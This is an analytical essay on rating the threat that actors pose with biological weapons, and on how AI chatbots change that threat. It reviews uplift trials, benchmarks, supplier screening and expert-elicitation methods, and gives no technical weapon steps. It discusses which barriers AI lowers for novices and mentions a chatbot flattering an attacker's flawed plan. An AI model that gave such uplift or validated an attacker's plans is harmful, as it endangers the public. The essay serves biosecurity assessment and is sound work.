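A man might be certain that the weapon would kill (5) and fairly sure that he could avoid the police (4), but have serious doubts about his own skill (2). His rating is 2, the lowest of the three scores. Removing his doubt about his skill could raise the rating to 4, but further praise of the weapon would not change it.

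The scale doesn't compare biological attacks with other kinds. Someone may believe that a biological attack would probably work and still choose a bomb because it seems more reliable. The assessor can only note this preference, perhaps under desire, since the actor's wish to use biological means in particular is then rather weak.

### Wanting it and thinking it possible

In one hypothetical case, a student wants to kill as many people as he can but is convinced that he could not carry out a biological attack, so he gets 5 for desire and 1 for expectation. In another, a microbiologist is sure that she could carry out an attack but finds the thought repugnant, so she gets 1 for desire and 5 for expectation. Both have an intent of 6, but the student would become more dangerous if somebody persuaded him that an attack could work. The microbiologist would need a reason to kill people, which better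 information about biology would not give her.

Prunckun makes a similar distinction when he describes how to stop an opponent's spying. An organisation can make the opponent lose interest in the information, for example by making it seem worthless, or lose confidence in being able to get it. Someone who sees only the total score for intent would not know which of these to try.

The microbiologist example also shows a problem with Prunckun's rule that a group may go on a watch list if there is evidence of three of the four inputs. She has expectation, knowledge and resources, so the rule, read literally, would allow her and most of her colleagues to be listed. The simplest remedy is to require a desire rating of at least 2 for anyone on the list.

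*Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on Karnofsky's writing about AI risk, suggests that few if any people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one. The fear is that AI will let people who want to use one acquire the skills to make it. They might also come to believe they have those skills when they don't.

### How AI can change expectation

An AI system can raise a novice's expectation without raising his ability, because he often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. He may mistake a tidy but seriously flawed plan for progress, and if the chatbot also praises the plan, he may stop doubting his own skill. He may also think the conversation is private when the company is monitoring it, which would give him false confidence that he won't be detected. This argument is based on what chatbots can do rather than on experiments with people who want to commit murder.

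A simple calculation shows how much false confidence might matter:

expected successful attacks = people who want to attack × share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds

In an invented example, 1 per cent of 1,000 people attempt an attack and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If an AI system teaches them enough to double their chance of success, the number rises to 0.2. If it only flatters them, so that 3 per cent make an attempt, the number rises to 0.3, a larger increase than the teaching causes.

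That comparison assumes that the 20 extra people are as able as the ten who would have tried anyway. They probably aren't, since some of them held back for good reason. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, flattery raises the expected number of successes to just 0.12, so the teaching is clearly worse. Failed attempts also give the police more opportunities to catch people. A rise in expectation therefore deserves attention, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a point of expectation is worth as much as a point of knowledge.

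A chatbot's refusal can lower a person's expectation of success. If a man was counting on the chatbot to make up for his lack of training, he loses his main reason for confidence when it declines to help. He may also start to wonder who is reading the conversation. His expectation might fall from 4 to 2 while his desire stays at 4, because the refusal does not address his grievance. The effect lasts only as long as he believes he has no other source of help, so a rating made the day after a refusal needs an early review.

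A failed attempt gives the actor good reason to doubt their competence, but it can also teach them something. If expectation falls from 4 to 2 and knowledge rises from 2 to 3, the total drops by a point even though the actor has become more capable. Some actors aren't discouraged by failure. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo kept trying despite repeated technical failures. Assessors should therefore look for evidence of how the actor responded to the failure.

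Public discussion can raise expectation too. Cronin warned that governments could add to the incentive for chemical and biological terrorism by exaggerating its danger. Alarming claims about what AI lets amateurs do could have the same effect, particularly on people who never test them. This is a reason to keep such warnings accurate, but hardly a reason to stop giving them.

### What investigators can't observe

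All of this assumes that the assessor has enough evidence, and Vandepeer doubts that assessors of non-state actors often do. Governments can photograph another country's tanks and read its military budget, but a small group may have no large equipment to photograph, and an unknowable number of people may have picked up basic knowledge from the internet. Vandepeer concludes that assessors may need direct access to a group to confirm its capability, and that without such access an attack may be the first confirmation.

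Intent is also hard to infer from what people do or say. Travel, training and watching a possible target may be preparations for an attack, for a burglary, or for something legal. A leader's speeches may not reflect what a semi-independent cell is planning, and the leader may be lying. Intentions also change, sometimes very late. In the attempted London bombings of 21 July 2005, one of the five men carrying bombs reportedly dumped his in a bin and walked away. Another of those later convicted had come to police attention three times before the attempt, but no one had identified an intention to attack. Vandepeer also discusses the possibility that adversaries do not know their own intentions, in which case even a perfect record of their thoughts would not show what they were going to do.

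More data helps only up to a point. In Operation Pendennis, an Australian terrorism investigation, police collected over 97,000 telephone calls and around 16,400 hours of recorded conversation, but they had to suspect the group before they could record it. AI could help investigators search a collection that large. But Kathleen Vogel, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, argues that AI systems have a limited ability to infer why an actor would want biological weapons, and that missing or corrupt data can lead them to mischaracterise a threat.

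The usual reply is that a rating can include a level of confidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates several pathways through which AI might increase the attempt rate, success rate and severity of attacks, and gives a confidence level for each. For capability transfer, it rates an increase in attempts as unlikely and an increase in success as highly likely, with moderate confidence. Moderate confidence means that there are documented cases as well as projections, and low confidence means that there is a plausible mechanism but no empirical support.

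An assessor can do the same for intent. "Desire 3, moderate confidence" could describe the group whose leader praised epidemics, and "desire 3, low confidence" a group known only from one informant. The reader then knows which rating is more likely to change. When investigators have already identified the actor, this answers much of Vandepeer's criticism. The confidence levels could still be wrong, and assessors have little to check them against, because even the few past biological attacks differ widely in who carried them out and how (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

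A confidence label is not enough when scoring an unidentified person. Suppose an assessor rates such a person's capability as modest, with 2 for knowledge and 2 for resources. With no evidence of intent, desire and expectation could each be anything from 1 to 5, so the total could be anything from 6 to 14. That range includes scores in three of the five bands on Prunckun's scale, from "negligible" to "medium". Writing "10, low confidence" would hide how little the assessor knows, because 10 is only the middle of the range.

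Choosing the top of the range for safety doesn't help either. *Towards a robust β research design* (2020), an article on reasoning in intelligence analysis, explains that intelligence analysts care most about not missing a threat, while scientists care most about not claiming relationships that don't exist. The analysts' priority would favour a 14, but every unknown person with modest capability would then get 14 too, and the score would no longer help anyone decide whom to investigate.

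Vandepeer cites the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who writes that after September 2001 analysts began studying vulnerabilities instead, because terrorists' intentions and capabilities were hard to assess. They asked what an attacker could damage, which they could answer without knowing who the attacker was. Analysts using Prunckun's method assess vulnerability in a later step, but for people who have left no trace, it may be better to start there and leave desire and expectation unrated.

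## Rating capability: knowledge and resources

Assessors have much more published evidence about knowledge than about desire or expectation, because researchers can give volunteers an AI system and a task and measure how well they do. But most of this evidence concerns answering questions or writing plans, and almost none concerns resources.

### What counts as knowledge

Knowledge covers written information, planning and tacit knowledge. A learner driver can read the manual (written information) and work out a route (planning), but will keep stalling the car until he has practised with the clutch (tacit knowledge). A chatbot can supply the manual and the route in seconds and explain why the car stalled, but the learner still has to practise.

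Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to follow a documented procedure from start to finish, or to spot common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions can take years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes usually takes years.

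They conclude that inexperience is a weak barrier, because the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic skills that a great many people have. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites much lower estimates, of only about 30,000 people worldwide with both the skills and the access to materials. These figures count different things, since a biology degree usually involves some laboratory practice but doesn't provide materials. They also depend on the difficulty of the attack being considered, as does any rating from the table below.

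| Level (constructed) | Evidence of knowledge for the specified attack |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | A proper search found no relevant study or training, and no plan beyond vague ideas |
| 2 Minimum | The actor can gather relevant information and outline a plan, but the plan has serious errors or the actor has no laboratory practice |
| 3 Medium | The plan is mostly sound, and the actor can do routine laboratory work |
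| 4 High | A specialist would expect the plan to work, and the actor has succeeded at comparable work and can correct common failures |
| 5 Acute | The actor has repeatedly succeeded at closely similar work and can solve problems that no document covers |

The actor gets the highest level whose whole description fits. Someone with a flawless plan from a chatbot but no laboratory practice therefore stays at 2. So does a laboratory technician with years of practice and a poor plan, but he could gain much more from the same chatbot because a good plan is all he lacks. On this scale, AI may give the most help to people who already have practical skill, rather than to complete beginners.

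A group's rating should depend on the members who would do the work. If only one member has laboratory training, the assessor should write that down, because the rating will fall if he leaves.

### Which evidence bears on what

| Evidence | Information | Planning | Tacit knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model's score on written questions | Yes | A little | No | No |
| A trial in which people write plans | Yes | Yes | No | No |
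| A trial in a supplied laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The actor's training and past work | Yes | Some | Yes | A little |
| The actor's purchases, premises and helpers | No | Some | No | Yes |

To score an actor with and without AI, an assessor needs to know the actor's starting level and how much AI would change it. The actor's history and purchases indicate the starting level. The assessor can estimate the change from test scores and trials, which indicate what an AI system does for people in general.

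### Why a high test score doesn't show practical skill

AI developers usually begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Several companies use the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model must say what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find by searching the web. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, noted that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

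A person who can use o3 may still deserve less than a 4 for knowledge. o3 received that score for answering questions that experts had written in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may leave out a crucial detail. Having a written answer also doesn't mean that someone has the manual skill to do what it describes.

A model's total score can also mislead, depending on which questions it gets right. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, imagine a model that fails three-quarters of the questions about tacit knowledge. If the quarter it gets right explains one dangerous task fairly completely, its low score understates the danger. They also compare two models on 100 questions in ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk. One model answers four questions correctly in every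 group and scores 40. The other answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, so it scores 50 but might know nothing about the aspects that matter most.

Ackerman and colleagues make two further criticisms of existing benchmarks that apply to a four-input score. The benchmarks rarely distinguish between actors, although a state and a small extremist cell would ask very different questions. They also leave out the parts of an attack that have little to do with biology, such as keeping it secret. An actor who is good at biology but careless about secrecy may never get as far as an attempt.

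A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. If a model can't answer basic questions about a subject, it probably can't teach the subject either, so companies could once use poor results to help rule out serious danger. According to METR's article, this no longer works because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. To find out what a person can do with a model, researchers have to test people as they use it.

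### Trials in which people write plans

In an early study from 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to explore how someone might plan an attack, and concluded that the chatbots could make dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues point out that no group worked without a chatbot, so the study could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

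Two trials in 2024 included that comparison. RAND, an American research institute, asked 45 people with varying experience of biology and chatbots to play attackers. Some groups had the internet and others had the internet plus a chatbot, and judges scored the plans they wrote. The chatbot groups did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a trial with 100 people, 50 with doctorates in biology and 50 students. It used GPT-4, then the company's leading model, and also found no statistically significant uplift. "Not statistically significant" means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference that large. The chatbots may still have made a difference, since a trial with few participants will often miss a moderate one.

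These results are out of date because the models tested were much weaker than current ones. The AI company Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, would give uplift to people with a basic scientific background. Part of its evidence was a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at six other companies, including OpenAI, so it presumably didn't count the older GPT-4 trial.

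*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026 with a larger study. It gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and mostly did a single task under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

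That is strong evidence that AI helps novices find and use written information, but the headline result makes them sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts novices' accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. These rounded figures give a ratio of only 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had plenty of time. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

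Later models have improved the plans further. In April 2026 Anthropic reported two more uplift trials, with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of that report, gives the average scores in the trial on virology procedures, which ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with a version of the model that can carry out a series of steps by itself. Participants using Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If one critical mistake is enough to make a plan fail, most of the plans made with Mythos Preview still wouldn't have worked, which would keep those participants at level 2 on the constructed scale.

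A smaller trial from November 2026, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), appears to point the other way. Novices were asked to plan the production of a virus using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a successful plan should contain. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but says that the trial was small, had a significant outlier and did not reach statistical significance. Such a trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial's stated purpose was also to compare Beam with another AI model, not with working without AI.

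### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical skill. Earlier laboratory studies were mostly short or had no more than ten participants. In this one, the non-profit Active Site studied 153 novices over up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had done the work.

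Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped, since two more in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent and reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

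After seeing the main result, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. In that model, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In one core task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems fair.

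The success rate of 55 per cent without AI may be the most useful figure for an assessor. That group started with almost no laboratory experience and had eight weeks to complete a task that the researchers expected to be hard for beginners. Participants seem to have learned more from working in the laboratory than from the chatbots. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it.

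Between the second and eighth weeks, the participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone who has only heard about chatbots may therefore have a higher expectation of success than someone who has relied on them in a laboratory.

### How far old results apply to new models

Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research on AI and biological risk was immature and often speculative, and that the evidence did not support the popular concern. Their main objection was that somebody with excellent information still has to acquire materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and they knew of no study that connected the information to those later stages. Their conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't extend to models released since. The objection about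 later stages is less affected by newer models, because it doesn't depend on how much a model knows.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenge the common reading of the laboratory trial as support for this view. On that reading, novices who failed despite good instructions must have lacked manual skill, so better chatbots wouldn't help much. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, the three researchers went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one core task. The task began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer, before any practical work.

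In the original data, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have made the right choices but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people reached the practical work with an approach that could have succeeded, which raises the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

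The reanalysis weakens the case that a lack of practical skill is what stops novices, but 41 per cent is probably too high for novices in general. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and might have done better at the practical work anyway. The figure also covers only one task in the sequence. It does show that the trial's disappointing result was partly due to poor information and planning, and newer models are better at both. The 2025 result therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a 2026 model, though nobody has measured by how much.

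According to METR's article, by a co-author of the original trial, trials might also understate ability because people need time to learn to use AI well. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to look at. But participants who used the models more did not do better, which is evidence against the idea that they simply needed more of the same help. Researchers don't yet know, according to the article, whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

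Forecasters expect only modest improvement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing the result, the median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40 per cent. After learning the result, the median respondent expected 7 per cent if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if they repeated it in 2030. Respondents had just badly overestimated the result and may have overcorrected, especially since they made these later forecasts before the reanalysis appeared. The virologists' initial error is still a reason for assessors to be cautious about basing a knowledge rating on a virologist's opinion.

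Some specialists are not convinced that chatbots have changed the risk much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called their net effect on present risk relatively limited, according to a September 2026 report by the Greek news site enikos.gr based on a *New York Times* analysis. He was more worried about models trained directly on biological data.

No published laboratory trial of comparable size has tested 2026 models on novices, although Reflection says it has begun laboratory work. None has tested whether AI helps a skilled team do something new. According to METR's article, this is much harder to study because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. No laboratory trial has tested technicians who have practical skill but no plan, either. Hong and colleagues did not ask anyone to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine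 the separate tasks into one project, and their trial did not cover release. An assessor has to rate all of these untested cases and steps by judgement.

Some of these gaps will close slowly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it ran. METR's article suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks. Even on that schedule, a knowledge rating would usually rest on a trial of models that are no longer the latest.

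### Resources

Resources are easier to observe than skill because money, people, time, equipment and materials often leave records. They are partly interchangeable, since an actor with enough money can often buy equipment or pay for help. The assessor should therefore rate the resources the actor could have after such exchanges within the specified period.

| Level (constructed) | Evidence of resources for the specified attack |
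|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | A proper search found nothing beyond an ordinary household's means |
| 2 Minimum | The actor has some money and spare time, but at least two of the five kinds of resource are clearly inadequate |
| 3 Medium | One kind is inadequate, and the actor has no credible way to obtain it |
| 4 High | All five are adequate for one attempt, or the actor has a credible way to fill the only gap |
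| 5 Acute | The actor has secured all five, with enough left over for repeated attempts |

The assessor should name any missing resource next to the score. A rich group that can't get the materials and a well-supplied group that has run out of time both score 3, but the first might be unable to get the materials for years, while the second may only need a later deadline.

AI is most likely to affect time. If a project takes two months of reading and planning and eight months of physical work, and AI halves the reading and planning, the total falls from ten months to nine. If the specification allows the actor nine months, that changes time from inadequate to adequate. AI could save much more if it also prevented failed attempts, because each failure means repeating some of the physical work.

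The evidence for such savings comes mostly from experts' opinions and legitimate research. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the online summary, Mythos Preview gives specific information that saves experts time, and the median expert in Anthropic's tests rated its help at 2 out of 4, a level labelled "force multiplier". OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, to test how GPT-5 proposes laboratory work, analyses the results and suggests changes. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly uplift well-resourced actors. None of these findings measures how many weeks a malicious group would save.

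The effect of replacing staff with AI is harder to classify. An AI system raises the group's knowledge if it gives advice that would otherwise have required a specialist, and raises the group's resources if it does work that would have occupied a person for weeks. The assessor may count both effects, but shouldn't score a single answer twice. AI systems that act more independently could make the two effects even harder to separate. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or carried out the laboratory work unsupervised. According to the article, the nearer danger is likely to come from faster and cheaper planning and coordination.

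Materials are different because a supplier can refuse to provide them. If suppliers screen orders and customers, a novice with a good plan, plenty of time and a capable AI system may still score no more than 3 for resources. Governments have been tightening these checks. The United States has issued new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to an article in *Science* that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* listed in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND includes such screening among several layers of defence and warns that no single safeguard is enough.

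Such controls lower some actors' ratings much more than others'. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), an account of a policy analysis, says that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme. The assessor should therefore record which controls the rating depends on. If a government weakens its rules, a novice's resources rating could rise from 3 to 4 without the novice doing anything.

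The laboratory trial didn't test whether participants could obtain a building, equipment or materials, because the organisers supplied them. But the participants did show that resources can produce knowledge. A novice can gain practical skill from eight weeks in a working laboratory that they couldn't gain at home, whichever chatbot they use.

### From a trial result to a change of level

An assessor who uses the laboratory trial to judge how much a chatbot raises a novice's knowledge has to choose among three results. Completion of the core tasks was 0.79 times as common with AI as without it, which would lower the novice's rating if taken literally. The researchers' statistical model, which also drew on the other tasks, gave estimates of 1.32 times for the same outcome and 1.42 times for success at a typical task.

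If she picks 1.42, she has to decide how large an improvement one level represents, because the scale is ordinal and doesn't define this. The table below is a constructed example with three possible answers. If one level means success becomes twice as likely, the change is the number of doublings in 1.42, which is log₂ 1.42, or about 0.5 of a level. The columns for 0.74 and 2.62 use the two ends of the interval.

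| If one level makes success (constructed) | Change at 0.74 | Change at 1.42 | Change at 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as likely | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 3 times as likely | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 10 times as likely | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

The rating depends as much on the step size the assessor chooses as on the trial. If each level means a doubling, the estimate falls almost exactly halfway between no change and one level, so the result depends on how she rounds. If each level means a tripling, the estimate rounds to no change and the top of the interval to one level. If each level means a factor of ten, even the top of the interval rounds to no change.

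Danger also needn't rise in proportion to skill. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a future trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. An outbreak counted as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Under the doubling rule, the same uplift would add more than two levels of knowledge. Presumably the forecasters thought that few novices want to cause an outbreak, or that other obstacles would stop most of those who do.

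The assessor can compare the novice with the written levels instead of choosing a ratio. Without AI, a novice with no relevant training and only vague ideas scores 1. With a mid-2025 chatbot, he can probably gather information and outline a flawed plan, which fits 2. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues both support the change from 1 to 2. Neither supports a 3 for a novice working at home, because he has had no laboratory to practise in. With a 2026 model, his plan may be mostly sound, but he stays at 2 because he still lacks that practice.

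This method also depends on judgement, because its levels could have been defined differently. If level 3 had required only a sound plan, a 2026 chatbot might have raised the same novice by two levels instead of one. The assessor could write: "Knowledge 2 with AI, 1 without; moderate confidence; no access to a laboratory; laboratory evidence from mid-2025 models only; review when a newer trial appears."

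## Checking the ratings: agreement between raters and past attacks

A second assessor could read the same file on the novice with the chatbot and rate his knowledge 3 instead of 2. One way to check the ratings is to see whether different assessors give similar ratings from the same evidence. Another is to rate past attackers using only what was known before they acted, then compare their totals with what they did.

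### Rating alone before discussing

Experts in a meeting can easily follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") reduces this problem by having everyone answer privately before they talk. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it for conservation work, where people often have to estimate from little data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same steps for risks from AI.

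For a threat score, the organiser would give every rater the same file, containing the specification, the level descriptions and the evidence. Working alone, each rater gives every input a lowest plausible level, a highest plausible level and a best guess. They say how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the range contains the right level, and write down their reasons. The organiser then shows everybody the ratings without names. The group discusses the largest disagreements, and each rater privately rates again. The organiser combines this second set of ratings.

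Suppose one rater gives the novice 2 for knowledge, with a range of 1 to 3, and another gives him 4, with a range of 3 to 5. They discuss their ratings and find that the second rater thought he had worked in a laboratory, when he had only applied for a job in one, so she should change her rating. If they had agreed on the facts and still differed about how good his plan was, neither would have to change their rating. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* doesn't require experts to reach a consensus or even to change their first estimates.

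Raters can also spread their confidence over the levels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to do this for 24 risks, over three rounds, on a severity scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous AI capabilities got an average severity of 3.49, but the experts also gave, on average, a 21.5 per cent chance of the top level, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

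The written reasons help the organiser find careless answers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert gave identical estimates for every test task linked to a particular risk factor, although other experts expected that an AI system able to do harder tasks would help attackers more. The expert may have had a good argument for this or may have been tired.

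*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that raters include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity experts who can interpret AI test results. A four-input score also needs a rater who studies violent groups, because those specialists may not know much about desire.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the protocol by asking 76 participants in eight groups to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could later compare the estimates with what happened. Threat raters can rarely do this, so they mostly have to check their ratings against one another's.

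### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same level. But raters sometimes match by chance, and this measure treats a 2 and a 3 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa corrects for chance matches and counts larger disagreements more heavily. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) recommends it for two raters who use an ordered scale with at least three levels.

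weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this made-up example, two raters rated ten people for desire.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
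| Second rater | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The two raters agree on six people and differ by one level on the other four, so the average gap is 0.4 levels. The gap expected by chance is the average gap when each of the first rater's ten ratings is compared with each of the second rater's, regardless of whom they describe. Over those 100 pairs, it is 1.52 levels. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.52, or 0.74.

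That calculation uses linear weights, which count a gap of two levels as twice as bad as a gap of one. Quadratic weights count the two-level gap as four times as bad, and give 0.89 for the same ratings. Unweighted kappa gives 0.50. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" agreement and 0.89 is "near-perfect" by the labels in *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*. The organiser should therefore choose the weights before seeing any ratings, and report them.

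Kappa can be very low even when raters agree about nearly everyone. Suppose two raters each score 20 people for desire, giving 19 a 1 and one a 3, but they choose different people for the 3. They agree on 18 of the 20, yet weighted kappa is −0.05. Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity to very common categories as a limitation, but it is a useful warning in threat assessment, because the raters completely disagree about who might be dangerous.

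Kappa also assumes that the raters haven't influenced each other, so the organiser should calculate it from the first, private ratings, because agreement after the discussion partly reflects who was persuasive. Small disagreements on the inputs can also add up. If one rater scores all four inputs one level higher than another does, their totals differ by 4 points, a quarter of the range from 4 to 20.

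### The NATO matrix

*Beyond the dirty dozen* (Cieslak, Kortepeter and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar exercise for biological agents. NATO's biomedical advisers gave a scoring matrix and detailed instructions to 12 groups of biodefence experts in six NATO countries. Each group scored known agents from 0 to 3 on 12 attributes, such as how severe the illness is and whether treatments exist. The matrix rates agents rather than the people who might use them, so it doesn't measure intent.

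The researchers measured reproducibility by the standard deviation, which shows how far the groups' scores spread around their average. The groups agreed more closely about familiar threats than unfamiliar ones, which is awkward because the matrix was built to judge newly emerging diseases. The closer agreement on familiar agents may also come partly from the agents' reputations, since experts in different countries read much of the same literature.

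Cieslak and colleagues were surprised that anthrax, which biodefence planners have worried about for decades, scored as less threatening than many other agents. It scored lower partly because countermeasures are readily available. They suspect the scores were off because the matrix didn't weight its attributes, and they recommend choosing weights to suit the purpose of each assessment. They may be right, but the experts' earlier opinion of anthrax could also have been mistaken. Agreement between groups doesn't show which explanation is correct, because 12 groups can apply the same faulty matrix in the same way.

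They conclude that the study's greatest value is its list of attributes, which is close to what Vandepeer found about capability and intent. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* reviews several such scoring methods, apparently including this one, and reports that many lacked data for critical criteria.

### Experts who disagree about the likelihood of an attack

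*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) surveyed 59 experts about biological weapons and the misuse of research. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of each other's answers and can then revise their own. According to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*, the experts' opinions still varied widely. On many questions, those trained as biological scientists thought the use of biological weapons less likely than the others did. Experts over 50 thought an attack more likely than younger ones did.

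The survey doesn't show which group was right. Biologists may know better how difficult the work is, or they may be reluctant to believe that their own field is dangerous. Either way, the person who picks the panel can influence the average rating. Suppose biologists typically rate some threat 2 and other specialists rate it 4. A panel of eight biologists and two others would average 2.4, and a panel of two biologists and eight others would average 3.6. An organiser should report the ratings by profession as well as the average.

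An older survey shows that time may do little to settle such disagreements. In 2004 and 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar asked experts on security and weapons proliferation to estimate the chance of a major biological terrorist attack, with numerous deaths, within ten years. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the 79 answers, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 20 and an average of 32.6.

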